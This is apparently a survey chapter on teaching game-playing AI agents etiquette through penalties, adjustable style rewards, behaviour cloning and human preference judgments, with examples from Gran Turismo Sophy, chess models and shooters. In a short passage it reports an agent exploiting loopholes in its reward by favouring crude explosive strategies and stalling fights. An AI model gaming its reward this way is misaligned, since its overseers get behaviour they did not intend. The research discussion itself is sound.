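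Sophy's more obvious weakness in July was hesitation. On the last lap at Sarthe, one of the agents passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked and let him through when he attacked again. The agents also drove too slowly when another car was 40 to 80 metres ahead. Sony AI blames gaps in training. Sophy had rarely practised with cars at that distance, and its practice opponents couldn't catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of being passed. The team added the missing situations, improved the practice opponents and built a test that imitated Yamanaka's pass to discard agents that braked. In October, one of the agents overtook Yamanaka at almost the same spot and held its position.

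Sophy's manners therefore came partly from selection. The penalties made well-mannered agents more likely, but people still had to pick them out. The team trained batches of agents, tested them and chose the best by hand for the events.

### How practice opponents change an agent's manners

Agents trained with the same penalties can behave quite differently depending on whom they practise against. The Sophy team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them at Sarthe against copies of the October Sophy. The first group contained only the game's built-in AI drivers, the second contained earlier agents that tended to cause accidents, and the third was the mix of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents used for Sophy.

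Agents trained against the mixture of opponents scored best and caused the fewest questionable collisions. Those trained only against the built-in drivers got middling scores and caused many collisions, because their opponents had been too similar to prepare them for others. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned that driving near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away and were not very competitive.

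The invented example of the agent beside a rival helps explain this last result. If aggressive opponents raise the chance of an undeserved collision from 4 to 20 per cent, a 1-point penalty takes 0.2 points from the agent on average, twice what it gains by holding its line, so it gives way even though the penalty hasn't changed. Designers therefore can't choose the right size of penalty until they know who the agent will practise against.

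Ordinary self-play also leaves an agent unprepared for human drivers. A human may brake for a corner slightly earlier than a copy of Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of the car and be penalised. Wurman and colleagues note that in chess and Go, one player's poor choice doesn't get the other penalised.

Some situations also arise only if an opponent happens to cooperate. For example, to make a slingshot pass, a driver must follow another car closely down a long straight, which may never happen in a race. A retired competitive driver helped the team choose a few such situations on each track, and the agents practised varied versions of them throughout training. Designers who want to teach etiquette can stage rare situations in the same way.

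### Can a penalty work without assigning blame?

Human players complain about penalties that ignore who was at fault. In TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7’s penalty system is still fundamentally broken*, Rhys Wood describes approaching a tight chicane at Suzuka with one car ahead and one behind. The driver behind braked too late and hit him, pushing him into the car ahead, which spun off the track. The game gave Wood a three-second penalty and the driver behind nothing. He also complains of penalties for hitting a barrier after another car has shunted him into it, and for cutting a corner after a tap from the side. This is one player's account, but it shows why contact alone is not enough to assign blame, since a steward would have traced the accident back to the driver who braked too late.

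Sophy's reward, as the team describes it, has the same fault. An agent in Wood's position would have lost reward for both contacts, with a larger penalty for hitting the car ahead, even though the car behind had pushed it into that car.

The objection seems right about fairness to human players, but it matters less for penalties used in training. An undeserved penalty can ruin a person's race, whereas in training it is one of a huge number of results that shape the policy. Undeserved penalties somewhat discourage the agent from driving near other cars, and designers can limit that effect with a small penalty and sensible practice opponents. Missed offences do more harm because training leads the agent towards them. This is probably why a crude rule that sometimes penalised blameless driving worked better for Sophy than finer rules that sometimes missed offences.

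The method still depends on racing software registering every contact, which let the designers apply a small penalty to every collision, including kinds they had not thought of. Many breaches of etiquette trigger no such signal, such as blocking a doorway to torment a teammate or gloating after an easy win. Even in racing, the any-collision penalty does nothing about a driver who blocks dangerously without touching anyone. For norms like these, designers have to write the finer rules that kept failing, or ask people to judge the play.

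### Letting users adjust the style

Sophy's designers fixed one balance between aggression and restraint. Players may want different balances, and training a separate agent for each would be slow. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, train a single agent whose style a user can change during play. They divide the reward into two parts:

r = r_task + Σ θᵢ rᵢ

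Here r_task rewards the main job, such as winning a fight. Each rᵢ rewards one style, and θᵢ is the weight on that style. The training system draws new weights at the start of each episode and gives them to the agent along with its view of the game. The agent practises with many settings, so a user can later choose one without retraining the agent.

For example, suppose a fast lap earns 100 points for the task and causes 6 units of tyre wear, while a gentle lap earns 95 points and causes 2 units. The style reward is the negative of the tyre wear. If the style reward has a weight of 1, the totals are 94 for the fast lap and 93 for the gentle one, so the agent drives fast. With a weight of 2, the totals are 88 and 91, so it drives gently.

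Capobianco and colleagues gave a Gran Turismo agent adjustable styles for overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. Saving tyres or fuel let the agent go up to 60 per cent longer before a pit stop, but saving as much as possible slowed it by two to three seconds a lap. A negative weight on saving tyres rewarded tyre wear, and the agent learned to drift, sliding the car through corners.

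Aggressiveness depends instead on how much room the user tells the agent to leave, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. The agent loses reward when another car is closer than that. If the sideways gap is 0.5 metres, the sideways part of the penalty is 0.25 with a margin of 0.75 metres and zero with a margin of 0.25 metres. In five-car races, agents with smaller sideways margins won more often, whether they started at the front or behind, but they also had more collisions. Agents with larger margins backed away from opponents.

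A user who turns this control therefore changes etiquette as well as style. At some setting, hard racing becomes dirty racing, and the designer cannot find that setting by counting collisions. Stewards could watch races at different settings and mark where they would start giving penalties. The game could then offer players only the settings on the acceptable side of that point.

Researchers can also adjust an agent after training. The same Sony AI retrospective describes Residual-MPPI, a method that adds a planner on top of Sophy's policy. It can, for example, make Sophy drive more conservatively with as few as 100 laps of new data, compared with 80,000 for the baseline method.

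### Styles in Horizon Forbidden West

Capobianco and colleagues ran their largest tests in Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game whose heroine fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. The agent had 18 style weights. The researchers tested it on 20 styles, including a default with every weight at zero and one that discouraged its favourite weapon, in 57,000 battles against 19 kinds of machine. For most styles, the style score is the share of damage that the agent did in the requested way. For removing parts such as canisters, it is the share of those parts that came off. These are some of the results:

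| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 1.00 |
| Spear (melee) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Skykiller | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.96 |

How much a style lowers the agent's win rate depends on how much it restricts the agent. Using the Skykiller, an explosive spike thrower, barely lowered the win rate because the agent already relied on it by default. Fighting with a spear lowered it by 17 percentage points, mostly in battles with the toughest machines. With the shock damage style, the agent won nearly every fight, but less than half its damage counted towards the style. An agent trained only on shock damage raised the style score to 0.56, but its win rate fell to 0.71.

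The test that discouraged the Skykiller comes closest to etiquette, since players sometimes consider it unsporting to use an overpowered weapon. With a negative weight, the average damage from the Skykiller fell from about 1,917 points per battle to 25, while the win rate fell only from 99.8 to 97 per cent. A hand-written penalty can therefore enforce a norm against something the game can measure almost completely and with little loss in win rate, at least for an agent this strong with other good weapons.

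When the researchers changed the requested weapon in the middle of a fight, the agent switched in 0.7 seconds on average. During training, the system recalculated the reward for each recorded moment under four other style settings and learned from all the versions. Without this step, both win rates and style scores dropped significantly.

This agent also exploited loopholes in its reward. The researchers rewarded it for detaching or destroying a machine's parts. It learned to fire explosives that removed several parts at once, which the researchers call a crude strategy. Against the Burrower, the weakest machine, the agent never lost, but 5 per cent of its fights ran out of time. The researchers think removing parts brought so much more reward than doing the damage needed to win that the agent kept chasing the machine for a perfect shot.

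### Setting a target instead of a weight

A weight tells the agent to do more or less of something but does not say how much. Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, let the user set target numbers instead. In their small game, two teams of two compete for points by collecting coins, collecting diamonds near dangerous computer-controlled characters, or killing opponents. Six numbers describe how an agent plays: the shares of its score that come from coins, diamonds and kills, its total score, its average distance from its teammate and how much of the map it visits. At each step, the agent earns

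r = λ × (d_before − d_after) / |b|

Here *b* is the list of targets and |b| is its length as a vector. The two *d* terms are the distances between the agent's statistics and the targets before and after the step, and λ is a constant that the researchers set to 10. With two statistics whose targets are 0.6 and 0.8, |b| is 1. If the agent moves from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.48, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the reward is 10 × 0.1, or 1 point.

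The agent usually came close to its targets for where its score came from. It did worst on distance from its teammate, who had separate targets, and it tended to roam more than requested. An agent trained only to score settled on a single style, collecting diamonds. Cilan and Özgövde also built a version of CARI, an earlier method with adjustable weights. Its play clustered at the extremes, while their method also reached moderate styles. They suggest using a real player's statistics as targets, so that an agent could stand in if that player loses their connection. They leave a study with human players to future work.

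All the statistics start at zero, so over a whole match this reward adds up to 10 × (1 − final distance / |b|), apart from a slight discount on later rewards. Because the total depends only on the final statistics, an agent that gets 40 per cent of its score from fair fights receives the same reward as one that gets 40 per cent by killing players whose connections have dropped. The targets control how much an agent kills but not the circumstances in which it kills, which are what most etiquette is about.

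### Letting a language model write the reward

Sony AI says Sophy's reward had eight components and took years to balance. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, try to automate most of that work. They give OpenAI's GPT-4o an instruction and a list of the variables the game records, and it writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking. A person comments on the best agent, and GPT-4o uses the comments to write the next set of rewards.

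Because training is expensive, the system first discards rewards that disagree with GPT-4.1's earlier choices. If a reward agrees with *P* of *n* choices, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n

A reward that agrees with 80 of 100 choices scores 0.6, and one that agrees with 50, no better than chance, scores 0. The system trains agents only on the highest-scoring rewards.

Ma and colleagues report that the resulting agents are competitive with Sophy. They worked with one car on one track, and the human comments came from a member of the team. Good race results also don't show whether stewards would approve of the driving. The researchers start from the hypothesis that current models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as people can. That hypothesis needs a direct test for etiquette, with stewards and the model judging the same incidents, including some where the faster driver was in the wrong.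 If the model tends to judge a tap acceptable when it wins a place, the system will favour rewards that don't penalise it. But the finished reward is still code, so a designer can read it and see the penalty for a tap, which is much harder with a reward model trained on preferences.

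## Learning norms from recorded human play

Behaviour cloning can learn a norm without a formula for it, because the policy copies what people usually did in the recorded games. The best measurements of how well this works come from chess. People have played over a billion games on the website Lichess, which publishes the moves, the players' ratings and, for many games, the time left on each clock.

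### Predicting human moves

Chess programs that play to win predict human moves poorly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead. These versions matched human moves only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Limiting the search made Stockfish weaker but no more human, and its strongest versions were the best predictors of human moves at almost every skill level. Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent of human moves.

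The researchers then trained a network of Leela's type, Maia, on human games. They made nine models, each from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900 (the Lichess average is about 1500). Maia takes the position and the last six moves by each side as input and predicts the next move. Its models matched between 46 and 53 per cent of human moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those in its training games. When the researchers had Maia search ahead for better moves, as chess programs normally do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

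No model can predict every move, because people of similar strength often choose different moves in the same position. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, so cloning reproduces how a group plays, including its mistakes. But few chess moves are polite or rude, so accuracy at predicting moves is little evidence that a model has learned etiquette.

### When to resign

Resigning is closer to etiquette. The rules let a player give up a lost game but do not require it, and many players find it rude when an opponent drags out a hopeless position. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that learns from recorded human games when players resign and how long they think.

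Allie treats a chess game as a text in which each move is a word. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 355 million parameters, and it learned from 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022. It uses the players' ratings, the time limit and the moves so far to predict the next move (which can be a resignation), how many seconds a person would take over it, and who will win.

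Allie matched 55.7 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.6 per cent for whichever Maia model best suited the players' ratings. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning when it assigned resignation a higher probability than any legal move and forecast a result below −0.9 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1. By this test, Allie resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human had resigned, and in 0.1 per cent of those where the human had played on.

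The second figure is small, but the risk accumulates over a whole game. If each of 40 turns carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk, Allie would resign too early in about 4 per cent of games. The real errors probably cluster in lost positions, where resigning a few moves before a particular human would is hardly a fault.

Zhang and colleagues also put Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where the programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. In a survey afterwards, 28.9 per cent strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, and 24.8 per cent said so of Maia. The gap was wider for enjoyment, at 38.6 against 27.5 per cent. Everyone knew they were playing a program, which makes the answers on humanlikeness hard to interpret. Players who had faced the same version of Allie also disagreed about its resignations. One wrote that it "resigned at the exact time a human would", a second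 had never got it to resign, and a third had expected a resignation that did not come. The 86.4 per cent comes from positions that humans reached. Allie may be less reliable in positions it reaches itself, and these few comments give some reason to check, though they can't settle the question.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, gave a model the clock as well. Their transformer takes in the 64 squares of the board plus four extra items: the time limit, each player's remaining time and the pace of recent moves. They trained a twin that was nearly identical but had its clock readings set to zero, then compared the two on 1.5 million positions:

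| | With clock | Without clock |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves matched, all positions | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Human moves matched, under 5% of time left | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Average error in thinking time | 2.33 s | 3.45 s |
| Predicted resignations that were real | 29% | 20% |
| Real resignations that the model predicted | 45% | 50% |

With clock information, the model's predicted resignations were more often correct, though the model missed slightly more real ones. The test positions included 7,476 resignations, about one in every 200 positions. The model found roughly 3,400 of them but also predicted about 8,100 resignations where the player had carried on, so most of its predicted resignations were wrong. Allie's published figures are much better, but the two tests used different games and different rules for deciding when a model counts as resigning. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tried their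 model against people.

### Imitating one player

A model of a whole rating band doesn't describe any particular player. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), researchers further trained a Maia model separately on the games of each of 400 players. These personal models predicted their own players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points better than the best Maia model. The researchers could also almost always identify which of the 400 had played a sample of games by checking which model best predicted the moves.

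Training a model to imitate one player takes a lot of data. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a personal model beats the general one only when at least about 5,000 of the player's games are available. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) first finds which of a fixed set of well-documented players a player new to the model resembles, then adjusts the model to the new player's own games. According to Carlson's *Matilda* (2026), this method needs about 20 games.

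Carlson's program describes each player's style with 32 numbers. Adding these numbers improved its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in blitz games for players rated above 3000, perhaps because the program already had the players' ratings and a strong engine's analysis of each position. Players do seem to be identifiable from their moves, but perhaps mostly from their favourite openings. A model that reliably identifies a player could still fail to resign when that player would.

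### Cloning in an action game

In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained a network to imitate human players of the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. They had neither the short list of legal moves nor the nearly perfect records available for chess. Their script joined public matches as a spectator, followed whichever player was doing best and saved the screen 16 times a second. They then used hand-written rules to infer which buttons the player had pressed. For example, a drop in ammunition meant the player had fired. After training the network on 95 hours of play collected this way, they trained it further on about three hours from a single expert.

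The finished agent played about as well as a casual gamer. It also paused halfway through turns, as if its mouse had reached the edge of the mat, and an earlier version sometimes shot at chickens. Its routes around the map followed those of the players it learned from. Further training on three hours of one expert's play visibly changed its style. On a measure where 0 means identical routes, its distance from the expert fell from 0.53 to 0.35, and its distance from the public players rose from 0.45 to 0.94.

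Recent datasets are far larger. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, use more than 8,300 hours of human play to train an agent that plays several 3D games. Cloning is also used commercially, in Forza's Drivatars. It appeals partly because it can copy human style. *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often play very differently from people. Designers can also combine the two methods by using a cloned policy as an anchor during self-play.

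### Averaging over players with different manners

In early trials, Pearce and Zhu's agent chose mouse movements that minimised its average squared error. Where some players would take the left path and others the right, it headed for a point between the two paths. Pearce and Zhu solved this by having the agent give a probability to each of a fixed set of movements.

A clone that learns the probability of each action can still mix different players' manners. Suppose 60 per cent of players always spare an opponent whose connection has dropped and 40 per cent never do. A clone that can't tell the players apart gives sparing a probability of 0.6. If three such occasions arise in a match and the clone decides each separately, it spares all three opponents 22 per cent of the time, none of them 6 per cent of the time, and some but not all of them 72 per cent of the time, which no player in the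 example would do. Always taking the most likely action would make the clone consistent, but it would erase the minority's custom.

Clones also average over circumstances. Dziwniel and Lu found that their model without a clock played slightly too weakly when people had plenty of time and too well when they were nearly out of it. In the last 5 per cent of their time, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average, while the model without a clock predicted 3.1 seconds and the model with one predicted 1.3. To check that the clock made the difference, the researchers took positions from real time trouble and changed only the clock and pace readings. People had blundered in 11.6 per cent of the most hurried positions, and the model with the clock blundered in 11.4 per cent. When the readings showed plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent.

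The usual remedy is conditioning, which means telling the policy whose play, or play in what circumstances, it should predict. Allie does this for skill with two learned lists of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one. For a player rated *k*, it blends them:

e = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.6, so the blend is 60 per cent weak and 40 per cent strong. If the records label each match as ranked or casual, the same method could use that label to help an agent learn both groups' manners and use the right ones in each kind of match.

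The past moves of a game can also help, because a player who has spared one opponent will probably spare the next. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports that adding the last 20 moves to a chess model raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and that adding time information raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2 per cent. The model with neither must therefore have scored only about 47.6 per cent, which is a low starting point. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gained less from past moves, about 3 points, and Dziwniel and Lu gained 0.7 from time information.

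### Choosing whom to copy

Designers can also avoid averaging by copying fewer people. Pearce and Zhu's agent did better when they trained it only on players carrying one type of rifle, 28 per cent of the data, because snipers move and aim differently. They followed the best player on each server, which made sense because they wanted a skilled agent. This rule is risky for teaching etiquette, because if following a norm makes players win less often, the top scorers may include a disproportionate number of people who break it.

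Designers who train a system on the highest-rated games without checking who played them can end up copying machines rather than people. Carlson checked the accounts behind the strongest players' games on Lichess and found that declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's terms supplied 76 to 98 per cent of the raw data above a rating of 3000. There were almost no such accounts among club players.

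A clean record doesn't prove that a player has good etiquette, because a racing driver who never gets near another car also has no penalties. It would be better to select drivers by how they behaved when they were close to other cars. The selection should still include some messy races, since the imitators that Yang and colleagues trained only on the best encounters did worse than the others.

### Copying a habit without its reason

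A clone can predict an action correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver can predict braking well from the light alone. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the road, and drives better. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem.

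A clone could fail to learn etiquette in the same way. In recorded races, a slow car that is letting the leader past has usually been moving left for several frames already. A clone that sees its own recent steering may learn to move left only when it is already doing so, which means it would never start.

This fault can't be detected from accuracy on recordings. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V that compared cloned drivers with and without a history of the car's path. The driver with the history predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse, covering about 145 units of distance against 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The evidence that past moves improve chess models comes mostly from tests on recordings, so it doesn't rule out this kind of confusion.

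To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with many different subsets of its inputs hidden. They then look for the subset that gives the best policy, either by asking an expert what to do in situations where the versions choose different actions or by letting the versions play and comparing their rewards. The second option takes less effort but doesn't suit etiquette. If courtesy loses points, a version that ignores the input behind it will score higher, so designers would need to ask people instead.

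Recordings sometimes leave out the reason for a player's action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cloning may fall short of the expert when a hidden factor influences the expert's actions. For example, a player might spare an opponent because they agreed on a truce over voice chat, which Pearce and Zhu's agent couldn't hear. More recordings without sound would not contain the truce either. Yue and colleagues argue that larger models and datasets improve causal reasoning, and that may well help when the cause is on the screen.

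### Errors that build up

The damage from a clone's small errors depends on whether it can recover from the unfamiliar positions they lead to. Suppose it makes an error once in 1,000 steps. If it always recovers at once, it will make an average of 0.1 bad steps in a 100-step match. If it never recovers, the average is about 5, and in a 200-step match about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

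Allie learned the rules of chess only from games. In human games, its preferred move was legal practically every time, even when the king was in check, but in games made of random moves, its preferred move in check was legal 96.6 per cent of the time. If an agent can break a written rule that applied in millions of recorded positions, it's likely to be less dependable on an unwritten one. Pearce and Zhu's agent got stuck about once every ten minutes and navigated badly in a part of the map that people rarely visit.

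A method called DAgger addresses this by letting the clone play, asking an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and adding the answers to the training data. For example, it could teach a racing agent what to do after it has spun another car, which careful drivers seldom demonstrate. But an expert has to be available to answer. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes an entry to a competition that banned extra data, which ruled out DAgger. The entry used cloning alone and came fifth of ten finalists.

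### Restraint leaves little trace

Resigning appears in the record of a game because it is an action, but restraint looks like ordinary play. Suppose a team has 10,000 recorded matches of a shooter and wants its agent to learn not to kill opponents whose connections have dropped. In all those matches, a player gets a clear shot at a disconnected opponent only 50 times, and holds back in 45 of them. If matches last ten minutes and are recorded at 16 frames a second, the agent has 96 million frames to learn from. Those frames include only 45 moments when a player follows the norm, and the log of each shows only the player walking on.

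Training does little to teach the policy this norm of holding back, because learning it barely lowers the total penalty. A common penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where *p* is the probability the policy gave to what the player did. On the occasions when the norm applies, a policy that gives holding back a probability of 0.5 has a total penalty of 34.7, while one that has learned the norm and gives it 0.9 has a total of 16.3. The difference of 18.4 is about 0.0000002 per frame. Predicting how people walk around corners slightly better, by 0.001 per frame, would lower the total by 96,000.

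The other frames may also train the network to do the opposite. If the records contain a million clear shots at opponents who are standing still for some other reason, and players take 95 per cent of them, a network that fails to detect the small disconnection icon will learn to shoot disconnected players too.

Ordinary data cleaning can then remove what little trace of the norm the recordings contain. Pearce and Zhu filtered out periods when the player stood still, and their agent improved when they used fewer sequences without a kill. Both steps make sense for teaching an agent to fight, but here they would discard many of the 45 moments, because a player who holds fire gets no kills.

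### Making rare occasions count

The obvious remedy is to show the network the rare occasions more often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this when they trained a second network to predict blunders, drawing half of each training batch from positions where the player had blundered. The network clearly beat simpler methods, but it had 182 million blunders to learn from. For the 50 occasions in the shooter to make up 1 per cent of the training data, the team would have to repeat each about 19,000 times, and the network could memorise the 50 scenes without learning what they have in common.

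Giving rare events extra weight also distorts the agent's estimate of how common they are. Dziwniel and Lu counted each resignation 20 times in training. If the true chance that a player resigns is *p*, such a model tends towards

q = 20p / (20p + 1 − p)

When *p* is 0.05, *q* is about 0.51, so an agent that resigned whenever *q* passed one half would resign in positions where only one person in 20 would. This may help explain the model's many false alarms. In the shooter, an agent with the same bias might refuse to fire at opponents who are merely waiting in ambush. The team can correct for the weight afterwards. It should also repeat all 50 occasions equally in the training data, both the five when players shot and the 45 when they didn't. Otherwise the agent will learn a stricter norm than the players hold.

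New examples are better than repeated ones. A studio could stage disconnections in test matches, much as the Sophy team staged rare overtaking chances, and record what volunteers do. However, people may behave better when they know somebody is watching. Staging and repeating can strengthen only the norms that somebody has already noticed. For any others, the team has to rely on whatever the network learns from the unedited records.

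More data would help with that. Ten times as many matches would contain about 450 moments of restraint, which would be the same share of the frames but more varied. A larger model alone may do little. When Zhang and colleagues doubled Allie's size, its accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas halving its data lowered it by 1.0. They had already used a whole year of Lichess blitz games, but video could supply more data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) cloned play from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games. That averages at most 40 hours per game, which would contain about one moment of restraint at the rate in the shooter example.

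## Learning norms from players' judgments

Some forms of restraint, such as not shooting a disconnected opponent, leave almost no trace in recorded play. They can still be obvious to a judge who sees one player shoot and another walk past, so preference comparisons can, in principle, teach an agent a norm that nobody has stated.

It is much less clear that players' judgments teach agents norms in practice. The closest experiments tested whether agents completed tasks or adopted a requested style. None directly tested etiquette, and in each, someone had already specified the desired behaviour in words or code. They still show which parts of the method work and where it could fail to pass on a norm.

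### How the method works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. The agent plays, people compare pairs of clips of its play, and the reward model trains on their answers, all at the same time, so the rewards change as the judgments come in. A judge can call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.

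The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the total is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers assumed that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people make mistakes even when the choice is easy. Even a clip with a far higher score therefore has only about a 0.95 predicted chance of being preferred, so an occasional mistake has little effect on the training.

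The clips lasted one or two seconds, and judges took three to five seconds to compare each pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Some agents did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but one never got past the first level of Qbert. The experiments tested task success because each task had a true score that the researchers could check.

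In a further test, the researchers taught an agent a style of driving in the racing game Enduro. The game normally rewards players for passing other cars, but the researchers preferred clips in which the car stayed level with the traffic. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent did so for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. It would never have learned to drive this way from the game's score. However, the researchers judged these clips themselves and knew exactly what they wanted.

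The same work contains one small sign that judgments can convey something nobody wrote down. In ordinary Enduro, judges had instructions to reward passing. They also tended to reward progress towards a pass, which the score doesn't count, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the score with the same kind of reinforcement learning. This is evidence about skill, though, and a judge who recognises a promising approach to a pass may not notice bad manners as readily.

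### Choosing which clips to compare

A norm that rarely applies will rarely appear in randomly chosen pairs. Suppose 2 per cent of clips show a rude act. The chance that exactly one of two random clips shows it is

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

so about 39 of 1,000 pairs differ on it. In nearly all the others neither clip is rude, and the judge decides on different grounds. At four seconds a pair, the judge works for more than an hour and spends less than three minutes on pairs that could teach the norm.

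The reward model's overall accuracy will hardly reveal the problem. If the model has learned nothing about the rude act and guesses on those 39 pairs, it gets about 20 wrong, which lowers its overall accuracy by only two percentage points. A team should therefore measure accuracy separately on pairs where only one of the two breaks the norm.

The remedy is to take clips from situations where the norm applies. If half of these clips are rude, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs will pair a rude clip with a polite one. The team can do this without stating the norm, but it has to guess where norms might apply. Developers of a racing game could pick every moment when two cars are within two metres of each other, and developers of a shooter could pick every moment when a player has a clear shot at somebody who isn't moving. This is far easier than writing a penalty, but it will miss norms that apply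 only in situations the team didn't think of.

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs automatically by training several reward models and picking the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This may well find borderline passes, but if every model has failed to learn the icon that marks a disconnected player, they will all make the same wrong prediction. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

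Judges can compare two clips more easily if both start from the same situation. A studio can load a saved moment from a match and have the agent play on from it twice, or have a person and the agent each play on from it once. If one player shoots and the other walks on, the judge can see that the second player could have shot but chose not to.

People can also compare two groups of clips instead of two single clips, as in *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), because the difference between groups is clearer. This suits play style, since a driver may take one corner cautiously by chance, but doing so ten times in a row looks like a habit. It suits etiquette less well, because a verdict on ten clips doesn't show which act the judge disliked. Verdicts on whole cases in the League of Legends Tribunal had the same problem.

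*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that comparisons of single frames can be easy to collect. Christiano and colleagues found single frames much less useful than clips on their robot tasks. They would probably be even less useful for etiquette, because a picture of two touching cars doesn't show which driver braked late.

### What to ask, and whom

Christiano and colleagues asked judges to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and listed what was good and bad in each game. Passing cars was good in ordinary Enduro but bad when the agent was supposed to stay level with other cars, so the same two clips could get opposite judgments. The reward model learns from the judges' answers to the question they were given, so the wording of that question is one of the most important choices a team makes.

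Asking judges "Which is better play?" encourages them to reward skill. Asking "Whom would you rather play with?" gets them to consider manners, but they may also favour an opponent who is easy to beat or a teammate who wins matches for everyone. "Which of these would other players here accept?" is closest to Bicchieri's normative expectations, and researchers could pay judges a bonus for matching the most common answer, as Krupka and Weber did. None of these experiments compared the wordings for etiquette. A simple test would be to give the same 200 pairs to three groups of judges, ask each group a different question, and see which pairs get different answers.

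Judges also need to know the norms. The contractors who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. That is long enough to learn that a submarine mustn't run out of air, but not to learn why City of Heroes players despised teleporting enemies to the guards. Regular players know such things, but they will disagree with each other more than contractors who all work from the same list.

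Careful judgments cost far more than quick ones. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. The organisers of a 2022 Minecraft contest asked judges to answer several questions about each pair and give a written reason. Judges took about five minutes per pair, and the organisers spent $14,849 on 3,049 usable comparisons, or nearly $5 each. A team that wants thoughtful judgments about manners should expect to pay closer to $5 per comparison, which is another reason not to waste comparisons on clips of empty road.

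### Marking moments in a simulated playroom

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to judge an agent by marking moments on a timeline instead of comparing pairs of clips. The agent, which had first learned by behaviour cloning, acted in a virtual house where people gave it spoken-style instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Other people then watched recordings of five-minute sessions and marked when the agent got closer to the goal or further from it. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions.

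The researchers thought two whole sessions too different to compare, so they treated each mark as a comparison within one session. A positive mark means that the judge prefers the situation after it to the situation before it. The reward model learns a score *U* for the session so far, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that score:

r = U(after) − U(before)

If *U* rises from 2 to 3 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, then falls to 1.5 when the agent drops it, the rewards are 1 and −1.5.

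The agent trained this way, with continued cloning alongside, succeeded in 89 per cent of live interactions with people, significantly more than with cloning alone. That is 92 or 93 per cent of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). The experiment tested task success, and the person giving the instructions had stated the goal, so the judges didn't have to apply any unstated standard.

Marks have an advantage for etiquette because judges see a whole session and choose which moments matter, so they might mark a rude act that the team hadn't thought of. But people mark events, so they usually don't mark restraint. A judge would probably mark a shot at a disconnected player, but not the choice to walk past one. The agent could still learn from negative marks to avoid shooting disconnected players, as long as it sometimes shoots them.

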